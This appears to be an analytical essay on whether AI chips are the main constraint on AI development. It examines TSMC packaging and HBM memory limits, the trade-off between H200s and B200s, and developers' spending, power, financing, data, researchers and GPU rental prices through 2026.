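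Adding packaging capacity is faster than building a wafer factory. Equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and TSMC's monthly CoWoS packaging output may reach 200,000 wafers in 2027, according to market rumours reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). At that rate, a full year's output would be 2.4 million wafers. Nvidia has reserved 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected total, so that total must be below 1.7 million. If the rumours are right, packaging capacity will therefore grow by at least 40%.

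TSMC and outside companies such as Amkor also test the chips, and server makers such as Foxconn and Supermicro build them into racks. These steps seem to limit supply less. Wei said in January that he had checked the supply of racks and cooling systems and found it adequate so far. Once the racks are built, installation may take another three to six months.

### Output follows the scarcest part

A finished chip needs all of these parts, so

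$$\text{chips} = \min\left(\frac{\text{dies}}{\text{dies per chip}},\ \frac{\text{HBM stacks}}{\text{stacks per chip}},\ \text{packaging capacity}\right)$$

Suppose a chip needs two dies and eight memory stacks. In one month, the industry makes 1 million dies and 3.2 million stacks, and can package 450,000 chips. There are enough dies for 500,000 chips but only enough memory for 400,000, so output is 400,000. Making 20% more dies would not raise output. Making 20% more memory would provide enough for 480,000 chips, but packaging would limit output to 450,000, a gain of 12.5%.

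Industry accounts of the main limit have shifted in a similar way. Epoch AI thought HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. In January 2026, cloud companies told Wei that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". By July, Wei was saying that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed competition from Intel's EMIB packaging technology. Each source sees only part of the supply chain, so their statements don't establish which constraint is tightest. But if memory, chip production and packaging are all close to their limits, expanding one will raise output only until another runs short.

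### How many newer chips an H200 displaces

Scarce parts also force a choice between products. IFP estimated what American customers lose when Nvidia makes H200s for China. The H200 and the newer B200 use the same kind of HBM stack, with eight layers. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so 100,000 H200s displace

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{6}{8} = 75{,}000 \text{ B200s}$$

IFP puts the B200's dense 8-bit speed at 4,500 trillion FLOP/s and the H200's at 1,979 trillion. The United States would therefore lose 1.7 times as much computing speed as China would gain.

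IFP describes the figure as a maximum because IFP assumes that memory makers can't increase the supply of these stacks at all. It also assumes that Nvidia would otherwise put every stack into B200s for American customers, and that Nvidia has enough dies and packaging to do so. The ratio would be different if another part were scarcer. A B200 has two processor dies, each about as large as the H200's single die, so if dies were the limit, 100,000 H200s would displace about 50,000 B200s. The United States would then lose only 1.1 times as much speed as China gained.

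Nvidia's behaviour supports the idea that making more of one chip means making fewer of another. In March 2026, it reportedly stopped making H200s while it waited for Chinese approval and gave the factory capacity to Rubin. But Rubin uses HBM4, a newer kind of memory, so Nvidia can't move memory stacks from one chip to the other. SK Hynix and Micron make the dies for both kinds of memory on the same production process, so the trade-off still exists but takes longer to appear. The H200s Nvidia already has in stock, about 700,000 in late 2025, use no new capacity.

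### Phones, PCs and game consoles

Memory makers use the same factories to make memory for AI chips and for consumer electronics. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips drove up prices in the smartphone, car and game console industries in 2025. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected the number of phones and PCs sold to barely grow because memory was expensive. TSMC lost little, because it mostly supplies high-end phones, whose buyers are less sensitive to price.

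Memory makers have been very profitable. Wei said in July that he was jealous of one memory company's gross margin of 86%, which means its customers paid about seven times what the memory cost to make. TSMC's own margin was 67.7%, so its customers paid about three times what its chips cost to make.

Nvidia has reportedly cancelled all new gaming GPUs for 2026, the first such gap in nearly 30 years, to save memory for AI chips. American PC makers have been looking to CXMT, a Chinese company, for ordinary memory.

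Shortages have also reached some older kinds of chip. Chen (2026) reports in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* that factories with older processes were raising prices by July. Wei said in the same month that demand for older processes was not that strong, apart from areas such as power management chips and image sensors, so the pressure is probably uneven.

### Growing 2.5-fold a year and still short

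The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and the computing capacity of the total stock happened to equal that of about 20 million H100s. Nvidia sold roughly half of the chips but supplied over 66% of the computing capacity, so its average chip was about twice as fast as its rivals'. Google had the second-largest volume, mostly TPUs for its own data centers, followed by Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

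The computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year. The world's stock of this capacity tripled in 2025, so chipmakers added about 13 million H100e that year. If yearly additions grow at the same 2.5-fold rate, they would add about 33 million in 2026. Nvidia's share would be 22 million, close to the 23 million Epoch AI expects it to sell.

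TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. AI computing power can grow faster than this partly because chips are getting faster, so, as with the leading clusters, the number of chips has to grow only about 1.6-fold a year. TSMC also increases output from existing factories, converts 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production, and gives AI a larger share of its wafers.

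That last source of growth will run out. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to IFP, that AI will take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That increase would give AI chips 43% more wafers without any new factories. Taking all the remaining wafers, including those for phones, would then add only another 16%.

Demand is growing even faster. Google has said its computing capacity must double every six months, which means quadrupling every year. If every buyer wanted to grow at that rate, demand would be 16 times as high after two years, while the capacity added each quarter would be only 6.3 times as high.

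TSMC could end the shortage by raising prices until enough customers stopped ordering. Some customers have reportedly offered twice the normal price. But Wei rejects sudden fourfold or fivefold increases, which he thinks his customers wouldn't survive, and TSMC is reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by only 20% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). The size of the shortage therefore depends partly on TSMC's pricing. In November 2025, Wei put demand for 3-nanometre wafers at three times capacity, but that was demand at prices well below what some customers would pay.

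### New factories and new designers

TSMC used to stop adding capacity for a process once it had reached the planned level, but it has made an exception for the 3-nanometre process and is adding four factories.

| New 3-nanometre factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (its second factory there) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 |
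| Japan (its second factory there) | 2028 |

Construction of the Arizona factory was complete by January 2026, but TSMC needs at least another year and a half to install the equipment and start volume production. TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will eventually be in Arizona. This would reduce the danger of depending on Taiwan, though the supply would still depend on TSMC. In January, TSMC was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona, so Blackwell dies made there had to be packaged elsewhere.

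Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia. But these chips still need wafers and packaging from TSMC and memory from the same three suppliers. Amazon has recently obtained more 3-nanometre capacity, while Google reportedly couldn't get all the packaging it asked for in late 2025. As long as these inputs are scarce, the cloud companies' designs mainly change who gets the chips. They increase total computing power only if they provide more of it from the same wafers and memory.

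A second manufacturer would help more. Intel and Samsung both make advanced chips for other companies, and Elon Musk's companies have started a chip factory project called Terafab. Wei says there are no shortcuts for newcomers. In October 2026, TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, on the condition that TSMC ran the factory.

China has to build a separate supply chain because export controls also cover EUV machines. Without EUV, a factory has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and makes defects more likely. Estimates of China's output vary widely. IFP calculated in March 2026 that a million imported H200s would be about four times China's domestic production for the year. That implies domestic production of roughly 250,000 H100e, less than a third of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei alone.

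### Could the shortage turn into a glut?

Past chip shortages have often ended in gluts, because manufacturers order factories during a boom and the factories open after it has passed. Sales of a particular AI chip can also collapse when buyers move to a newer one. Nvidia's combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025 as buyers moved to Blackwell chips, which left Nvidia with a large stock of H200s. But buyers still had plenty of work for the older chips, and the typical price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025.

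TSMC takes the risk of a glut seriously. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be a disaster for the company. He also discounts what customers tell him because every chief executive is ambitious: "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC checks the progress of data centers to make sure its chips won't end up in storage, and by October it had sent its own teams to inspect sites and power supplies in the United States.

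TSMC also has a financial reason to expand cautiously. Its finance chief attributes much of the company's profitability to keeping its factories full through disciplined planning. TSMC has to pay for idle factories if it builds too many, while most of the loss from building too few falls on customers who can't get chips. It will therefore tend to build less than its customers want, although the threat of losing orders to Intel and Samsung gives it a reason to build more.

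To meet expected demand, TSMC raised its investment budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, but Wei expected spending in 2026 to add almost no output that year and only a little in 2027. In January he hoped that the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 or 2029. In October, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, after allowing for limits on electricity and its customers' finances. Wei couldn't say whether the gap would eventually widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

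Investors were less confident than TSMC, and Asian chip shares fell sharply on the day of the October call. TSMC has an interest in sounding optimistic, but it is also risking tens of billions of dollars on its forecast. The shortage could end within months if AI companies cut their spending, but large amounts of new factory capacity won't arrive until 2028.

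## Are chips scarcer than electricity, money, data and researchers?

Chips are in short supply, but a lack of electricity, money, data or researchers could hold an AI company back more. Whether chips are the "central input" depends partly on whether that means the input that costs the most, the one that is hardest to replace, or the one that would raise output most if the company had more of it.

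Suppose a company spends $120 million a year on chips, $50 million on staff and $20 million on electricity. It owns 12,000 chips, but its grid connection can power only 10,000. Two engineers wrote its training software, and nobody else could keep it running. Chips are the largest cost, but the engineers are the hardest to replace, since the company could rent other chips or a generator. Only more power would raise output. With a 10% larger grid connection, the company could run another 1,000 chips, whereas if it bought 10% more chips, they would go into storage.

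If a company can buy as much of every input as it wants at steady prices, its spending on each input is a fair guide to how much more of that input would raise output. The company will keep buying each input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much output as a dollar spent on any other. Adding 1% more of an input that takes 60% of spending would then raise output by roughly 0.6%. Spending is no longer a fair guide when an input is rationed. In the example, electricity takes about a tenth of spending but limits the whole output.

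### What AI companies spend

Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* covers the three developers for which Epoch AI had usable accounts. The shares below are calculated from its published dollar figures.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Zhipu AI (Z.ai), first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
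| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | at most 30% | 15% | 23% |
| Everything else | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |

Compute makes up 70%, 57% and 62% of the totals. The Chinese figures come from stock-market filings, but Anthropic's come from press reports and are less certain. In its filing for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported spending $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 56% of operating expenses. The share would be 64% without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, according to a press report cited by IAPS.

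Compute spending is also growing faster than staff. Epoch AI finds that it quadruples each year at Anthropic and triples at OpenAI, which has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports that the number of employees grows 2.4-fold each year at Anthropic and doubles at OpenAI.

These figures overstate the cost of the chips, because the rent for compute also covers the building and its power. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data center. If the same share applies to rented compute, servers account for 34–42% of spending at the three developers, which is still more than any of them spends on staff.

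### Electricity and buildings

Electricity costs little compared with the machines that use it. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build, about two-thirds of which goes on servers and networks, and $0.9 billion a year to run. Doubling the running costs would raise the five-year total by only 11%, from $42.5 billion to $47 billion.

But a site without power produces nothing. If $26 billion of servers and networks last five years, each month without power wastes about $430 million of their value. A developer can therefore afford to pay well over the usual price to get power early, which helps explain the gas turbines near Colossus 2 and the gas plant at Abilene.

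Chips have waited for power and buildings. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that the company lacked finished, powered buildings rather than chips, and that some chips might sit in inventory as a result.

Suitable sites are scarce because each one needs several things at once. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists a large power connection, finished grid work, permits, equipment and a builder with projects under way. Anthropic is getting 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity from five sites with different developers, so that it doesn't have to wait for one company to prepare them all.

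The chip analyst Dylan Patel thinks power won't be a lasting problem in the United States. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with him, says the country can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, and that memory and processors will be the tighter limits. That may be too little power. If chipmakers add 33 million H100e in 2026, at about 1.2 H100e per kilowatt, the new chips will need roughly 28 gigawatts of IT power. If the United States gets three-quarters of them, matching its share of known AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, it will need 21 gigawatts before cooling. The power needed for each year's new chips would also grow about 1.8-fold a year, because the computing capacity sold grows 2.5-fold and compute per watt improves by 40%. Patel's conclusion therefore holds only if the country adds more power each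 year than it did the year before.

Finding enough power in one place is harder still. If the trend found by Pilz and colleagues continues, the leading machine in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, about seven times the IT power of Colossus 2.

### Money

The Information calls capital, "not compute", the primary bottleneck in building AI data centers. It spoke to executives at Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which buy chips and rent them out. These companies must pay for chips and buildings long before they collect rent, so credit may well be their main limit. It is less likely to be the main limit for developers with fast-growing revenue.

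Anthropic is a good test, because it made large plans while it was still fairly small. In November 2025 it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue and announced a $50 billion investment in infrastructure. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project:

- $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the deal buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
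- $15.2 billion pays for the five data centers. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them on Anthropic's behalf.

Suppliers that profit from the project carry much of the risk. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, will cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt. Google gives similar support to Fluidstack's rent. The largest part of the supported debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while $4.5 billion without support pays 8.5%. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders might have asked for much more on an unsupported loan of that size, but they were willing to lend the $4.5 billion on Anthropic's credit alone.

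Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The longer term is less clear. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips in this way by 2028. At the same amount per gigawatt, Broadcom would have to support around $600 billion, and one deal of $30 billion is little evidence of whether it could.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, although the payments are spread over up to two decades. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the first year. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third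 quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also offered shares worth $56 billion to $63 billion.

Its suppliers look weaker. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, facilities or regulatory approval. The cloud company Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise money. If Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its facility, $34.9 billion of its contract ends. These clauses show where the parties expect trouble, but they don't mean that a supplier has failed.

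Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. His company SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and would gain if smaller suppliers failed, so his claim needs independent support. Some new companies can still get credit if a bank takes the risk. Forkast reports that J.P. Morgan provided a $1.3 billion letter of credit for Volta, a seven-month-old startup in Anthropic's supply chain.

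The big cloud companies are also nearing the limit of what they can fund from income. Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of five of them would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Stewart gives projected spending of $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. Anthropic's compute spending, at a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion, would pass $2.5 trillion within three years if it kept quadrupling every year. Only very rapid revenue growth could pay for that. So far revenue has kept up. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year, about as fast as its compute spending.

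### Data

The supply of human writing can't grow as fast as computing power. If developers use extra compute to increase parameters and data in equal proportion, five times as much compute requires about 2.2 times as many tokens. A developer that started with the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3-8B and increased compute fivefold every year would need 300 trillion tokens after about two and a half years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text exist, after allowing for some repetition, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

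Developers can use chips to make more data. A model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ FLOP to write a token and $6N$ to train on one, so generating synthetic text with a model of the same size adds about a third to the compute needed for training. If a filter rejects nine tokens out of ten, generating the text takes more than three times as much compute as training on the tokens that remain. OpenAI used some of its research compute in 2024 to generate synthetic data, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

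Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data: tasks in environments that can check the result, such as programming problems with automatic tests. The model generates its own attempts, but people still have to design good tasks, and many kinds of work have no reliable automatic check. A shortage of data therefore becomes partly a need for more chips to generate attempts and partly a need for more skilled labour to design tasks.

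### Researchers

Skilled researchers are scarce, and hiring one from a rival doesn't increase the total number. Their pay is high largely because they work with so much expensive compute. A salary of $10 million a year would rent about 340 H100s for a year at $3.39 an hour each. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a researcher paid that much would only have to make them about 0.03% more useful to cover the salary.

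A few experts could still be harder to replace than any particular batch of chips. But their knowledge spreads when they publish, change jobs or train colleagues. A rival can copy a method without hiring its inventor, but nobody can copy a chip this way. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* also predicts no hard limit on staff growth before 2033, although employee counts can't show whether the best researchers are becoming scarcer.

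Developers have begun to supplement researchers with compute. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the agents do useful research, developers can meet part of the shortage of researchers by using more chips. How much of the shortage they can meet this way depends on how easily labour and compute can replace each other.

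### Compute as a strategic resource

IAPS compares compute to oil and steel production in the twentieth century. It argues that compute is economically and militarily useful, scarce, concentrated in a few companies and countries, and possible to control. In 1941, the United States stopped selling oil to Japan, which could not produce enough of its own. IAPS considers advanced AI chip production even more concentrated than oil production. It takes the export controls on China as evidence that governments can restrict access to the chips, though imperfectly.

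John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution objects that scarcity leads to innovation, citing Chinese companies' more efficient training in response to the controls. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on imported chips and universities, which have little compute, would produce a growing share of new algorithms, but that the opposite is happening.

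This is a good reply to the claim that scarcity helps, but weaker evidence that chips are scarcer than other inputs. IAPS points out that Nvidia's flagship GPU costs three times as much as five years earlier, after inflation, but a given amount of computation has become cheaper. Concentration makes chips hard to replace and easy to withhold, but a company can't use it to decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on chips or on a power station.

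### Does the tightest limit move?

The rival view is that no input stays the main limit for long. In a teaching calculator from Stanford, usable compute grows only as fast as its slowest-growing component. By default, chip production grows 45% a year, network speed 35%, memory bandwidth 28% and energy 15%, so energy is the limit. If the user raises energy growth to 50%, memory bandwidth becomes the limit.

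Stanford presents the calculator as a toy, and its default result is doubtful. If compute per watt improves by 40% a year, 15% more energy supports 61% more compute, which exceeds the growth in chips. Growth rates also don't show which input is short today. If there were twice as much power as the chips needed, the surplus would last three years at the calculator's growth rates.

Events of the past year are better evidence. In September 2025, Nvidia's new B200 cost clearly more to rent than the older H200. By November, so many B200s had reached the market that the difference had shrunk to $0.28 an hour, according to the investor Tunguz. That same month, Nadella said Microsoft was short of powered buildings. By spring 2026 the difference was back to $1.80, and Tunguz described a sellers' market. The main change was that demand rose as coding agents became much more popular.

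The main constraint on AI development can change within months, and it can differ between Microsoft and a small cloud company. There is a good case that chips are the most frequent constraint, because a new chip factory takes three to five years to reach full output, while the largest data centers open in under two. If demand rises unexpectedly, developers can arrange loans and often temporary power before new chip factories are ready. The case is weaker where a site needs a new power station or transmission line, which can also take years.

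### Rents, idle chips and delayed contracts

Each possible shortage should leave different traces in the market.

| Scarcest input | Rent for working chips | Uninstalled chips | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | Few | Late deliveries from chipmakers |
| Power or buildings | High | Many | Missing grid connections or permits |
| Suppliers' credit | High | Few | Loans that fall through |
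| Developers' money, data or researchers | Low | Many | Cancelled orders |

Crosley (2025) reports in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* that one index of H100 rents fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. Rents then recovered, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a 40% rise and a rush for GPUs in spring 2026. A different index peaked at $2.94 on 25 May and then fell by 3–9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. Narahari (2026), who writes for a company that rents out GPUs, reports in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* that most offers in November 2026 were between $2 and $7, with a median near $3.39.

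The indexes cover different contracts, so they don't form one series, but their direction is still informative. New chips give about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the rent for an old chip should normally fall by about a third a year. At that rate, $2.36 in June 2025 would have become about $1.64 by May 2026. Rents well above that suggest developers had plenty of useful work for more chips and enough money to pay for them. A general shortage of data, researchers or developers' money would have pushed rents down.

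High rents for AI chips don't show whether chips or power are scarce, because the rent covers both. Waiting times to buy chips are more useful evidence. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* reports that buyers of Nvidia's Blackwell PRO cards waited three to seven months in early 2026. If buildings had been the main limit everywhere, unused chips would have piled up and the waits would have shortened. TSMC still expected a tighter chip supply in 2027 after allowing for its customers' limits on electricity and finance. Nvidia's stock of unsold H200s in late 2025 is weak evidence of a power shortage, because buyers had moved on to newer chips and sales to China were uncertain.

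IntuitionLabs also cites a report that the price of restricted Nvidia chips on China's black market more than doubled between January and June 2026. Smuggled chips come without a building or a power supply, so this price reflects a shortage of chips alone, though export controls caused much of that shortage.

Anthropic's purchases show how much a developer with plenty of cash will pay to avoid waiting. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at prices well above those of its long-term deals. It may have paid some of this premium because it had ordered too cautiously. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argues that Anthropic underestimated how fast demand would grow, while OpenAI ordered more. A developer that orders early enough can buy compute that isn't for sale at short notice. But being able to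 pay doesn't guarantee supply, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic as well as supplying it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own needs first.

Anthropic says its contracts depend on conditions such as financing, facilities and approvals, which suggests that limits other than chips could matter more later. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion involved falls due before October 2027. Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, is an earlier test of whether chips are still scarce. From January 2027, either company can begin to end parts of it with 90 days' notice. Working chips are still scarce if Anthropic keeps paying after its cheaper long-term capacity opens, but the shortage has eased if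 Anthropic leaves and SpaceX has to cut the rent to find another customer.
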